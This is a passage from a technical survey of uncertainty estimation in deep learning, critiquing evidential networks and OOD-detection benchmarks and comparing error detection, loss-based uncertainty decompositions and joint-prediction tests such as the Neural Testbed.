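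Shen and colleagues conclude that evidential networks are better understood as OOD detectors, closely related to the energy-based OOD detection that Liu, Wang, Owens and Li proposed in 2020. An ordinary classifier computes probabilities by exponentiating its output for each class and dividing each result by their sum. Energy-based detection scores an image by its energy, which is minus the logarithm of that sum. Training lowers the energy on familiar images and raises it on unfamiliar ones.

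In an evidential network, the Dirichlet parameters replace the exponentiated outputs, and their sum, S, replaces the sum of those outputs. Training pushes S toward C + ν on familiar images and toward C on foreign images, if the training data include any. The corresponding target energies are −ln(C + ν) for familiar images, which is close to −ln ν when ν is large, and −ln C for foreign ones.

If this reading is right, the statistical theory behind the loss should matter little. Shen and colleagues tested this by replacing the loss with a plain squared error between the logarithms of the network's parameters and those of the target. The networks detected OOD images about as well as before.

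The analogy is closest for prior networks, whose training objective includes a term for foreign images. The other methods have no such term, so a low S on foreign images must come from how the network happens to generalize. Yet the term didn't help in these experiments. On CIFAR-10, the prior network had an average AUROC of 0.76 over the four OOD sets, compared with 0.94 for belief matching, which saw no foreign images in training. The prior network's detection improved when Shen and colleagues removed batch normalization, a common way to rescale signals inside a network. This sensitivity may explain why earlier papers reported conflicting results for prior networks.

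Davies and colleagues found a different flaw in the original method. In their experiments on images and text, the network's total evidence was related to each class's misclassification rate. In some text tasks, a simple model given only the total evidence could predict an input's class about as accurately as the network itself. They attribute this to the penalty on wrong evidence, which lowers the total wherever classes overlap. The supposed measure of epistemic uncertainty therefore also rises with ambiguity, which is aleatoric. The effect was weak or absent in two methods that train on real or artificially generated OOD inputs.

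### Comparing with networks trained on fresh data

A fixed amount of uncertainty could still be about right for a particular training set. To measure how far off it is, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) compare it with a reference distribution in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They define this as the distribution of predictions that ordinary networks would make for one input if each were trained on a separate training set of the same size, drawn from the same source.

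The reference distribution measures how much the prediction depends on which examples happened to be in the training data. It also depends on the architecture, loss and optimizer, so Jürgens and colleagues don't treat it as the only correct reference. Its spread leaves out any error that all the networks share, but a later extension includes that error.

Suppose 90% of the labels at an input are positive, and an ordinary model predicts the share of positives among n training labels for that input. Across repeated samples of n labels, that share has a standard deviation of √(0.09/n), which is 0.095 for ten labels, 0.030 for a hundred and 0.0095 for a thousand. The two-class evidential target with ν = 100 has parameters 91 and 11, and its standard deviation is 0.031 in all three cases, so it is about three times too narrow with ten labels and three times too wide with a thousand.

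Jürgens and colleagues simulated inputs x between 0 and 0.5 and made the label positive with probability 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). They used 100, 500 or 1,000 training examples and estimated the reference distribution by drawing 100 training sets of each size. They trained evidential networks with nearly the same architecture on single training sets and compared the results on inputs from 0 to 1, half of which lay outside the training range.

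Networks trained with a loss like the one above, but without regularization, predicted almost no uncertainty, as the formula implies when λ approaches 0 and ν becomes infinite. With λ = 0.01, or ν = 100, their uncertainty was wider but still far from the reference, especially outside the training range.

Other evidential methods compute the loss from the averaged prediction alone. Parameters of 1 and 1 then give the same loss as 100 and 100, since both give an average prediction of 0.5, so the data don't determine the spread. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the starting weights, the parameters varied widely. Regularization reduced this variation.

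They also measured the distance between the evidential and reference distributions for six values of λ from 0 to 0.5. The distance stayed relatively high both inside and outside the training range, and changing λ made little difference. They describe the regularization term as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training set. The choice of λ sets this budget, and nothing ties the budget to how much the predictions would change with new data.

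This is a small, one-dimensional problem, and image networks might behave differently. But a direct comparison requires fresh training sets from a known source, which simulations can provide but ordinary image datasets can't.

### Why AUROC misses the fault

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't measure whether a model's uncertainty estimates are the right size. Any strictly increasing transformation, such as squaring a set of positive scores, leaves AUROC unchanged.

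AUROC also never compares two familiar inputs, so it misses errors in how the network ranks them, which no rescaling could produce. Suppose a ten-class evidential network is trained on 20,000 labels for one kind of image, 20 for another and none for a third, and behaves ideally on the third.

| Kind of image | Labels seen | Bayesian total | Evidential total, ν = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and common | 20,000 | 20,010 | 110 |
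| Familiar but rare | 20 | 30 | 110 |
| Foreign | 0 | 10 | 10 |

With C/S as the uncertainty score, both models have an AUROC of 1. But only the Bayesian totals show that epistemic uncertainty is much higher for the rare images than for the common ones, and that more labels for the rare images would help.

Results from Shen and colleagues show that AUROC can reveal little about this fault in practice. They built an alternative, bootstrap distillation, whose mutual information falls toward zero as training data grow. On CIFAR-10, it had almost the same detection scores as belief matching, whose mutual information stays flat.

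| OOD set | Belief matching | Bootstrap distillation |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.975 | 0.972 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.936 | 0.944 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.874 | 0.896 |
| Distorted CIFAR-10 | 0.988 | 0.982 |

For some purposes, a good ranking is enough. Jürgens and colleagues note that OOD detection needs only relative uncertainty, and think this probably explains why evidential methods do well at it. A factory that sends the 1% of its images ranked most uncertain to an inspector doesn't need to know what the scores mean. Shen and colleagues also accept evidential networks as efficient detectors.

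The size of the uncertainty matters when someone has to decide whether to collect more data or let a model act without a human. A score that never falls as training data grows can't show whether the model has learned enough. Even the ranking may fail when the task is to choose among familiar inputs, as in active learning, because the fixed target removes differences in uncertainty between common and rare ones.

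### The ranking is in doubt too

Hofman and colleagues' November 2026 benchmark casts doubt on how well evidential methods rank inputs. The numbers below are AUROCs, and the baseline is a single ordinary network.

| Method | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
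| Original evidential method | 0.735 | 0.743 | 0.861 | 0.890 |
| PostNet | 0.547 | 0.564 | 0.837 | 0.887 |
| NatPN | – | – | 0.256 | 0.220 |

Every evidential method scored below the single network in every column. PostNet ranked last of all the methods on ImageNet, doing little better than chance. The original method did better on CIFAR-10, where it ranked near the middle.

NatPN's scores are far below 0.5, which means it ranked most pairs in the wrong order. Shen and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.178 against SVHN when they used mutual information. When they used differential entropy, another measure of a Dirichlet distribution's spread, the AUROC was 0.670. The choice of measure can decide whether the same method looks useless or moderately useful.

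Contamination of the ImageNet test sets could explain small differences between methods, but probably not PostNet's deficit of more than 0.2. Shen and colleagues found a possible cause when they trained a PostNet with two internal features. PostNet estimates how densely the training data fill its feature space and assigns high uncertainty to inputs in sparse regions. This worked as intended within the feature space, but the network mapped out-of-distribution images to the same regions as in-distribution ones.

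Hofman and colleagues count these low scores against evidential methods' estimates of epistemic uncertainty. This inference has the same weakness as the earlier argument from high scores, because how well a method ranks inputs doesn't show whether its uncertainty is the right size. The derivation of the fixed target and the comparison with the reference distribution are better evidence against the estimates, and would remain so even if evidential methods had scored highest on the benchmark. The low scores do weaken the practical case for using these methods as detectors.

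### Repairs, and how their authors test them

Some evidential networks do badly because they fail to learn from some training images. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, showed that when a network assigns no evidence to any class for a labelled training image, the gradient of the loss vanishes, so the network learns nothing from that image. In a toy experiment with four handwritten digits, an evidential network stayed at 50% accuracy because it assigned no evidence to any class for two of the digits. An ordinary network soon classified all four correctly.

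To fix this, they add a term that raises the evidence for the correct class when it is very low. But the function that turns the network's outputs into evidence matters much more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 19.5% with the ReLU, 95.2% with the exponential function, and 95.4% with the exponential function and the extra term.

The extra term helps more when the penalty on wrong evidence is strong. In one such test on CIFAR-100, the original method's accuracy fell to 34.3%, while the version with the extra term stayed at about 70%. But the original had the lower calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy), at 1.6% against 26.4%, because it gave nearly uniform predictions for many images. The repaired network was usually right, but its confidence was much too low. Pandey and colleagues state that they study how evidential networks train, which is a separate question from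 whether the networks' uncertainty is reliable. They still include an OOD test, on networks trained with very few images per class.

Bootstrap distillation addresses the fixed target itself. Shen and colleagues train 100 ordinary networks, each on a random 80% of the training data, and then train one evidential network to reproduce the distribution of their predictions. This also addresses the problem with the coins, because the evidential network learns from a set of predictions for each image instead of a single label. The evidential network still takes little compute to run, but the method requires training the other 100 networks first. Detection was worse with fewer of these networks, particularly on CIFAR-100.

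An uncertainty estimate can shrink with more data and still be too small or too large. The random subsets used in bootstrap distillation overlap heavily, so networks trained on them may disagree less than networks trained on fresh data would. For a simple average of N measurements, the averages of random 80% subsets have only half the standard deviation of averages from fresh samples of size N. Neural networks are more complicated, partly because their random starting weights add disagreement. If bootstrap distillation halved all its standard deviations, a detection score based on them would not change, because the inputs would keep the same ranking.

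Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, estimate the label probabilities and the density of the training inputs separately, and use the density to set the amount of evidence. This avoids training a large ensemble. They prove that the resulting distribution concentrates as data accumulate, a property the fixed target lacks. Like PostNet, the method depends on a density estimate, so it could fail in a similar way if that estimate assigns high density to out-of-distribution inputs.

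Other recent repairs are still evaluated with detection scores. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) attributes excessive evidence to a penalty that applies only to wrong classes, and proposes a loss that keeps the evidence from growing too large. Its experiments include OOD detection, and it reports better results there than earlier methods. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives its method from a Bayesian formulation and compares it with other evidential methods on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by the area under the precision–recall curve. That measure also depends only on the order of the scores, so it would be the same if the network assigned ten times as much evidence to every image.

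## The same methods scored on several tasks

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh implemented 19 methods and scored them on 13 tasks, so their results show whether methods that do well at OOD detection also do well at other tasks. Evidential networks ranked poorly at OOD detection in the November 2026 benchmark, but two of them beat 16 other methods in the 2024 paper at detecting their own errors.

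For the main experiments, Mucsányi and colleagues trained 18 of the 19 methods on ImageNet, starting from the same pretrained ResNet-50. The remaining method was too unstable at that scale. Twelve of the 19 methods produce a distribution over predictions for each input. The researchers tried 14 ways to reduce this distribution to a single score, such as mutual information or the largest class probability, and used the best one for each task.

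Their OOD test mixed ordinary ImageNet images with an equal number of corrupted ones, at the second of five severity levels. The corruption lowered accuracy by 27%, but this is covariate shift, so a classifier can still label the corrupted images correctly. For label noise, they took an existing set of repeated human labels and used rank correlation to check whether a method gave higher uncertainty to images on which people disagreed. Rank correlation is 1 if two quantities put the images in the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated.

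The results include two methods not yet described. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) scores an input by the density of training data around it in a network's feature space. Loss prediction adds an output that estimates the network's own loss.

| Task | Best method | Worst method |
|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Mahalanobis distance | DDU |
| Error detection (are wrong predictions more uncertain than right ones?) | Original evidential method | Mahalanobis distance |
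| Selective prediction | Deep ensemble | Mahalanobis distance |
| Calibration | Laplace approximation | Loss prediction |
| Label noise | Original evidential method | Mahalanobis distance |

The Mahalanobis distance had an unfair advantage at OOD detection because it was the only method that learned from examples of corrupted images, at the same severity as the test images. Its lead disappeared at severity three. Mucsányi and colleagues consider its failure on label noise a strength, since a measure of epistemic uncertainty should ignore ambiguity. But it was also poor at identifying wrong predictions, which matters to anyone deciding when to trust the classifier.

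Across all the methods and scores, performance at OOD detection had a correlation of −0.25 with performance at error detection and −0.27 with performance at selective prediction. These results do not support using OOD detection as a substitute for either task, though the correlations are too weak to show that good OOD detectors are generally worse at those tasks.

Even error detection and selective prediction had different best methods. The evidential methods were good at assigning more uncertainty to their wrong predictions than to their correct ones, but they made more errors, and selective prediction scores depend on accuracy as well as on this ranking. Most methods were nearly tied on selective prediction, and few beat an ordinary single network.

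Rankings also changed with the dataset. When Mucsányi and colleagues repeated the experiments on CIFAR-10, the rank correlation with the ImageNet results was below 0.5 on nine of the 13 tasks. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports similar instability among dedicated OOD detectors across 17 domains. The Mahalanobis distance had the best average performance but failed on ImageNet, while the detector with the best worst-case performance did badly on CIFAR-100 and MNIST.

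### Aleatoric and epistemic estimates that rise together

The entropy decomposition should give one score for ambiguity and another for epistemic uncertainty, but on ImageNet the rank correlation between the two scores was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods that produce a distribution, and as high as 0.99. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.88 for 11 of the 12. Some of this correlation may be real, because epistemic uncertainty can also be higher for ambiguous images, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

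They suggest that the scores move together because both are computed from the same set of network outputs. A two-member ensemble shows how this can happen. A classifier's raw outputs for two classes determine the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the members' log-odds for "cat" always differ by 2.

| Log-odds of "cat", member 1 and member 2 | Probability of "cat" | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
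|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −1 | 0.73 and 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.111 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.95 and 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.050 |
| 5 and 3 | 0.99 and 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.009 |

The members' raw outputs differ by the same amount in every row. But converting them to probabilities shrinks differences near 0 and 1, so mutual information falls as the members become more confident. Expected entropy also falls, and the two scores rank the three inputs identically.

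This overlap undermines the common argument that OOD detection tests epistemic uncertainty because epistemic scores should beat scores that also reflect ambiguity. Mucsányi and colleagues found that expected entropy, the aleatoric half of the decomposition, almost always detected OOD images better than the epistemic half. If the benchmark measured how well a score represents epistemic uncertainty, expected entropy would usually be the better measure of it, even though by definition it leaves out disagreement between models.

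Their own benchmark also uses OOD detection as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Ideally, they would have measured how much a model's predictions vary across fresh training sets, as Jürgens and colleagues did in simulations, but they considered this impractical. Their conclusions about which methods capture epistemic uncertainty therefore depend on the proxy, but the correlations between the two halves of the decomposition do not, because measuring them requires no OOD data.

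### Matching the measure to the task

*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) bases the decomposition on a loss instead of entropy. A loss is a rule that assigns a penalty to a prediction once the correct label is known. Total uncertainty is the expected loss of the averaged prediction over the plausible label distributions. Aleatoric uncertainty is the loss that would remain if the true label probabilities were known before the prediction. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the two, which is the expected reduction in loss from learning those probabilities.

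Log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, and it gives the usual decomposition into entropy and mutual information. Brier loss uses squared differences between probabilities. Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so total uncertainty under it is 1 minus the largest averaged probability.

The choice matters for selective prediction, where a model answers its most certain inputs first. Suppose it answers three inputs with expected losses c₁, c₂ and c₃, in that order. The average loss is c₁ after one answer, (c₁ + c₂)/2 after two and (c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/3 after all three. These add up to

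(11/6)c₁ + (5/6)c₂ + (1/3)c₃.

The earliest answers carry the most weight, so the sum is smallest when the inputs are ordered from lowest to highest expected loss. Hofman and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. A model's own estimate of its expected loss is its total uncertainty under the same loss, so total uncertainty is the score that should be used to order the inputs.

Other scores can rank inputs in the wrong order. Suppose a model correctly gives three labels the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one input, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for another. Entropy is 0.69 for the first and 0.95 for the second, so a system that used entropy would reject the second. But the model's best guess is wrong 50% of the time on the first and 40% on the second, so rejecting the first would prevent more mistakes.

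Hofman and colleagues tested this with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on a forest cover dataset. The table gives the area under the curve of zero-one loss as the model rejects more inputs, so lower values are better.

| Score used to reject inputs | Log loss | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | 0.243 | 0.230 | 0.225 |
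| Epistemic uncertainty | 0.276 | 0.266 | 0.233 |

Of the nine scores, the matching score was the best and mutual information was the worst. The advantage of matching was less clear for other losses. When the task was scored by log loss, the total uncertainty scores based on log loss and Brier loss were nearly tied, at 0.916 and 0.915.

Mutual information may measure epistemic uncertainty well despite its poor result on selective prediction. A model can have no epistemic uncertainty about the flip of a fair coin and still predict it wrongly half the time. Selective prediction requires the model to reject that input, so even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would do badly on a dataset with many such cases.

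Mutual information detected OOD data better than the other two epistemic measures in every comparison Hofman and colleagues report, but its lead varied greatly in size. The AUROCs below are for SVHN as the OOD data.

| Training data and method | Log loss (mutual information) | Brier loss | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |
| ImageNet, dropout | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.857 |

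The zero-one measure is insensitive to many kinds of disagreement. If two networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.55, they agree on the most likely label, so their epistemic uncertainty is 0 under zero-one loss, even though their mutual information is 0.17. Hofman and colleagues suggest that log loss also helps because it penalizes overconfidence.

The Brier measure has a different weakness when there are many classes. Suppose two networks each spread their predictions evenly over 100 classes, with no classes in common. They disagree completely, but every probability is so small that the Brier measure is only 0.005. It is also 0.005 when one network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, the other gives it 0.8, and both give the rest to "dog". Mutual information is 0.69 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. This weakness may help explain the low Brier score on ImageNet, where a network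 can spread its predictions over a thousand classes.

These results are compatible with those of Mucsányi and colleagues. Hofman and colleagues compared mutual information only with other epistemic measures, so they don't show that it beats expected entropy or total uncertainty at OOD detection. They also warn that the result may depend on the type of shift and cite Li and colleagues' criticism of the benchmark.

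In active learning, the zero-one measure did best. A new label is most useful when plausible models disagree about which label is most likely, and the zero-one measure ignores other disagreements. Someone who chose an epistemic measure by its OOD detection score would pick mutual information and need more labels to reach the same accuracy.

### Detecting novelty and detecting error

The difference between these tasks matters most when a system has to decide whether to act on a prediction. A runtime monitor checks a model's predictions during use and rejects the unsafe ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers should test monitors on whether they reject wrong predictions, not unfamiliar inputs. The paper calls an input "out of model scope" if the model gets it wrong.

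A model can be right about an unfamiliar input. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 classifier was 93.7% accurate on ordinary images and still 80.4% accurate after a moderate increase in brightness. A monitor that rejected every brightened image would discard about four correct predictions for every wrong one it stopped. Models also make errors on familiar inputs, and even a perfect OOD detector would let those through.

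To measure the second problem, Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector using the true ID and OOD labels. They tested it with two networks on 27 OOD sets, which covered new classes, altered images and adversarial attacks (small changes designed to cause errors). On the sets with new classes, where every prediction about an OOD image is wrong by definition, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. It did worse on the other sets. They conclude that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

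They also compared six real monitors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, rejects inputs whose internal features fall outside the range seen in training. It caught the largest share of errors by a clear margin, but had no such lead in catching OOD inputs. Choosing a monitor by its OOD results could therefore mean choosing one that misses more errors.

Error detection is a better test of a monitor, but it is also a limited test of epistemic uncertainty. It mostly rewards total uncertainty, because a mistake can come from ignorance or ambiguity. Separating the two requires an estimate of regret, which a test set with one label per image can't provide.

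### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Benchmarks usually contain many OOD inputs, while a deployed model may see very few. Suppose one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of in-distribution (ID) inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, it would flag about 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and about 4,995 of the 99,900 ID inputs.

- OOD inputs flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- ID inputs flagged: 0.05 × 99,900 = 4,995
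- Share of alarms that are right: 95 / 5,090 = 1.9%

On a benchmark with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If its scores for each group follow normal distributions with the same spread, its AUROC is 0.99. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but a threshold high enough to make half the alarms correct would also make the detector miss half the OOD inputs.

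The rarity of OOD inputs also makes the problem that Guérin and colleagues found much worse. Suppose 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD, and the classifier is wrong about all of them and about 6% of the ID inputs. It then makes 100 errors on OOD inputs and 5,994 on ID inputs, so a perfect OOD detector would catch only 1.6% of the errors. With equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, it would catch 94%.

Some of the 4,995 false alarms may still be useful, because they may flag inputs the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier got all of those inputs wrong, every alarm would point to an error. If the false alarms fell on ID inputs at random, about 300 of them would point to an error, and only 8% of all alarms would. The OOD benchmark would give the detector the same score in both cases, because it counts every flagged ID input as a mistake.

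### Good detectors that can't rank their errors

Some methods are particularly likely to detect novelty without detecting error. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, studied methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single pass through one network. Many of these methods measure how close an input's features are to those of the training data. Researchers had tested them mostly on OOD detection, and Postels and colleagues examined whether the methods' uncertainty estimates also predicted errors under distribution shift.

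They trained each method on CIFAR-10 and added 15 kinds of corruption to the test images, each at five severities. They then measured whether wrong predictions had higher uncertainty than right ones. They call this calibration, but it is an AUROC for detecting errors and doesn't test whether the predicted probabilities are accurate. The table includes DCU, which fits a density to features from a network trained to tell individual images apart, and SNGP, which replaces the network's last layer with an approximate Gaussian process.

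| Method | OOD AUROC, SVHN | Error AUROC, corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| DCU | 0.992 | 0.794 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.937 | 0.850 |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.833 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.866 |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.673 |
| Entropy of a single network | – | 0.782 |

DCU detected SVHN almost perfectly but was little better than a single network's entropy at detecting errors. Dropout was the best method at detecting errors, although it was much worse than DCU on SVHN. The OOD ranking again depended on the foreign dataset. On STL10, another collection of photographs, the deep ensemble scored 0.875 and DCU only 0.725.

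Uncertainty scores based on feature density don't take the prediction into account, so they can be high for easy images and low for hard ones. Fog may give an image unusual features without making a truck hard to recognize, while an image on the border between cat and dog may have features that are common in the training data. SNGP, which bases its uncertainty on its predictions, was the only single-pass method that consistently beat the entropy of an ordinary network at detecting errors.

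Postels and colleagues also point out that a method can do well at OOD detection without using the predictive model at all. A separate program trained only to recognize house numbers could detect SVHN images with an AUROC of 1, whatever the classifier had learned. Its scores would contain no information about the classifier's epistemic uncertainty.

They found the same weakness in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of an image. In a driving simulator with changing light and rain, DDU detected errors with an AUROC of 0.467, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.854 for an ordinary network's confidence.

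These studies are several years old, and their image classification results come from small images. Mucsányi and colleagues later found that error detection on ImageNet hardly deteriorated as corruption increased, even when accuracy fell below 25%. The exception was the Mahalanobis distance, which is also based on features. On CIFAR-10, error detection deteriorated along with accuracy.

### Failure detection since 2025

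A test can detect that data has shifted without predicting how much the shift will harm a model's performance. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies models that output a set of labels intended to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. Three standard tests detected a shift in the data on all eight tasks, but their results had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the drop in how often the sets contained the correct label.

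A classifier's accuracy doesn't reliably predict its OOD detection performance. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) varied how image classifiers were trained and found that average OOD detection performance first improved with accuracy and then declined. The pattern differed between detectors, so a detector's score partly reflects how well it suits the method used to train the classifier.

Aviation researchers have adopted the idea of model scope for camera-based systems that help aircraft land. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for errors and recommends judging monitors by whether they predict a model's failures. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) defines scope differently, placing an input outside it if the model's internal representation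 lacks the features the model relies on, even if the image looks normal and the output is confident.

*TrustLoRA* (2025) combines the two goals. Its monitor should accept only correct predictions about known classes, rejecting new classes and mistakes on altered images of known ones. As the alterations became more severe, existing methods got worse at finding mistakes and at telling known classes from new ones.

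### OOD detection as a task of its own

The simplest defence of OOD detection is that it is useful even if it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty in general. A classifier trained on known animal species can't correctly label an image of a new one, and a biologist may want to see that image even if the classifier is bad at ranking its other mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes semantic shifts as knowledge gaps that need to be identified. Guérin and colleagues also want to include OOD inputs in tests of error detection, which often lack them.

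This defence is sound, but it implies that a high AUROC is evidence of good OOD detection and not, by itself, of good epistemic uncertainty estimates. It also means that if the goal is to find new species, an ensemble's mutual information should be compared with feature distances, separate detectors and classifiers with an extra "anything else" class. If those methods did better, that would be a reason not to use mutual information for that job, but it wouldn't show that mutual information was a poor estimate of how much the ensemble could learn from more data.

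## Tests in which the true uncertainty is known

An ordinary dataset has one label per input, which doesn't reveal the true label probabilities, but a simulation can supply the exact probabilities for any number of inputs. Exact probabilities are enough to check aleatoric uncertainty, and *ProbabilityBench* (2026) uses them for this purpose. They are not enough to check epistemic uncertainty, which depends on what a model could have learned from its particular training data. Some researchers test epistemic uncertainty by scoring a model's predictions for several labels at once, and others retrain the model many times on fresh data and measure how much its predictions change.

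### Predicting two labels at once

Suppose a model gives the labels "rabbit" and "duck" a probability of 0.5 each for a drawing. The drawing may be ambiguous, so that people asked to label it would split evenly. Or everyone would give it the same label, and the model hasn't learned which. A single label can't distinguish these cases, because the model's log loss is 0.693 whichever label it is.

Two labels for the same drawing, from two different people, can separate them.

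| Pair of labels | If labels are random | If the label is fixed but unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit, rabbit | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Rabbit, duck | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck, rabbit | 0.25 | 0 |
| Duck, duck | 0.25 | 0.5 |

If the label is in fact fixed, the two people agree. The random-label model then has a joint log loss of −ln 0.25 = 1.386, and the fixed-label model has a loss of −ln 0.5 = 0.693. With ten people instead of two, the losses are 6.93 and 0.693. If labels are random, half of all pairs disagree, and the fixed-label model's loss is infinite because it assigned those pairs a probability of 0.

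An ensemble's joint prediction is calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the labels within each member, then averaging over the members. If one member is certain of "rabbit" and the other of "duck", the pair "rabbit, rabbit" gets (1 × 1 + 0 × 0)/2 = 0.5. If both members assign 0.5 to each label, it gets 0.25. Averaging the members first would give 0.25 in both cases. Mutual information also distinguishes these two ensembles, but only the joint log loss depends on whether the disagreement between members matches the observed labels.

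The difference matters for decisions. In a game that pays a dollar for each head in 100 flips, a player chooses before each flip between a fair coin and a second coin that always lands on the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. Both coins have a 50% chance of heads on the first flip, so predictions for that flip alone give no reason to prefer either coin. A player who always flips the fair coin expects to win $50. A player who tries the second coin once, then keeps it after a head or switches to the fair coin after a tail, expects to win (100 + 49.5)/2 = $74.75.

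### The Neural Testbed

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, turned joint prediction into a benchmark. It works like this:

1. Draw a neural network at random. It gives every point in a plane a probability of having label 1.
2. Draw between 1 and 1,000 training points, and use the network's probabilities to draw a label for each.
3. Train the method under test on these labelled points.
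4. Draw ten new points with labels. Compute the probability that the method gives to all ten labels together, and the probability that the true network gives them.
5. Average the logarithm of the ratio between the two over many draws and many networks.

A lower score is better. Exact Bayesian inference with the true prior gets the lowest possible score on average, which is above zero because a limited training set can't identify the network. Exact inference has no such guarantee in OOD detection, where an exact posterior can have an AUROC of 0.

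The table gives the loss for one label and for ten, and includes four methods not mentioned earlier. Bayes by Backprop fits a simple distribution over the network's weights. A hypermodel is a network that generates the weights of other networks. Stochastic gradient MCMC samples from the posterior by adding noise to the training steps. Prior functions are explained below.

| Method | Accuracy | Loss, one label | Loss, ten labels |
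|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.792 | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.793 | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.792 | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel | 0.793 | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.790 | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Stochastic gradient MCMC | 0.796 | 0.122 | 0.947 |

The methods perform almost equally well when predicting single labels. When predicting ten labels jointly, deep ensembles, dropout and Bayes by Backprop do no better than one ordinary network, which treats every label as independent. The best three methods cut the loss by 19% to 31%. Deep ensembles beat a single network in every column of Hofman and colleagues' OOD results, so a method that is better at detection isn't necessarily better at joint prediction, though the two tests use very different data.

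A prior function is a random network that stays fixed during training. Each ensemble member adds one to its trainable part. Near the training data, the trainable part learns to cancel the random part. Elsewhere it doesn't have to, so the members' predictions still differ. Osband and colleagues plotted both ensembles and found that the boundary between the classes was nearly the same for all members of the ordinary ensemble but varied among the members with prior functions.

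The comparison somewhat favors this method because its prior functions came from the same distribution as the true networks, and few people know that distribution on a real problem. As with exact Gaussian processes, much of the quality of the uncertainty estimates came from the prior. Stochastic gradient MCMC had the lowest loss but needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

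To test decisions, Osband and colleagues gave a program 1,000 possible actions, each a point in a 50-dimensional space. A hidden random network set each action's chance of earning a reward. At each of 50,000 steps, the program drew one plausible network from its model's approximate posterior, took the action with the highest chance of reward under that network, and learned from the result. Methods with a low joint loss on the testbed lost much less reward. Loss on single labels had no significant correlation with lost reward.

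The ranking also held when the simulation changed. Joint losses stayed highly correlated across seven activation functions and five widths for the hidden network. Single-label losses were sometimes negatively correlated, as one might expect when the differences are so small.

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen et al., 2021) proves that a model with perfect single predictions can still make decisions no better than random guesses. It also proves that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's joint prediction has a KL divergence of K from the exact posterior's, acting on the model's prediction lowers expected reward by at most √(2K). A divergence of 0.02 lowers it by at most 0.2. From 0.5 upwards the bound is uninformative, since no decision can lose more than 1.

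### Which inputs to test together

A joint score depends on which inputs go into the batch. The testbed's random points work in two dimensions, but *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022) shows that they fail in higher dimensions. Its example is a bag of a million coins, each with its own unknown chance of heads. Ten random draws include the same coin twice only about once in 22,000 tries. Without repeats, the outcomes are independent, so a model that treats every flip as pure noise scores almost as well as the best possible one. In a simple classification problem with five or more dimensions, the scores of the best possible model and one that always predicted 50/50 differed by less than a factor of two, even with batches of 10,000 random inputs.

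Testing on a single input repeated ten times has a different flaw. A model that ignores which coin it is given and treats them all as one coin with an unknown bias would get a perfect score, because each batch contains only one coin.

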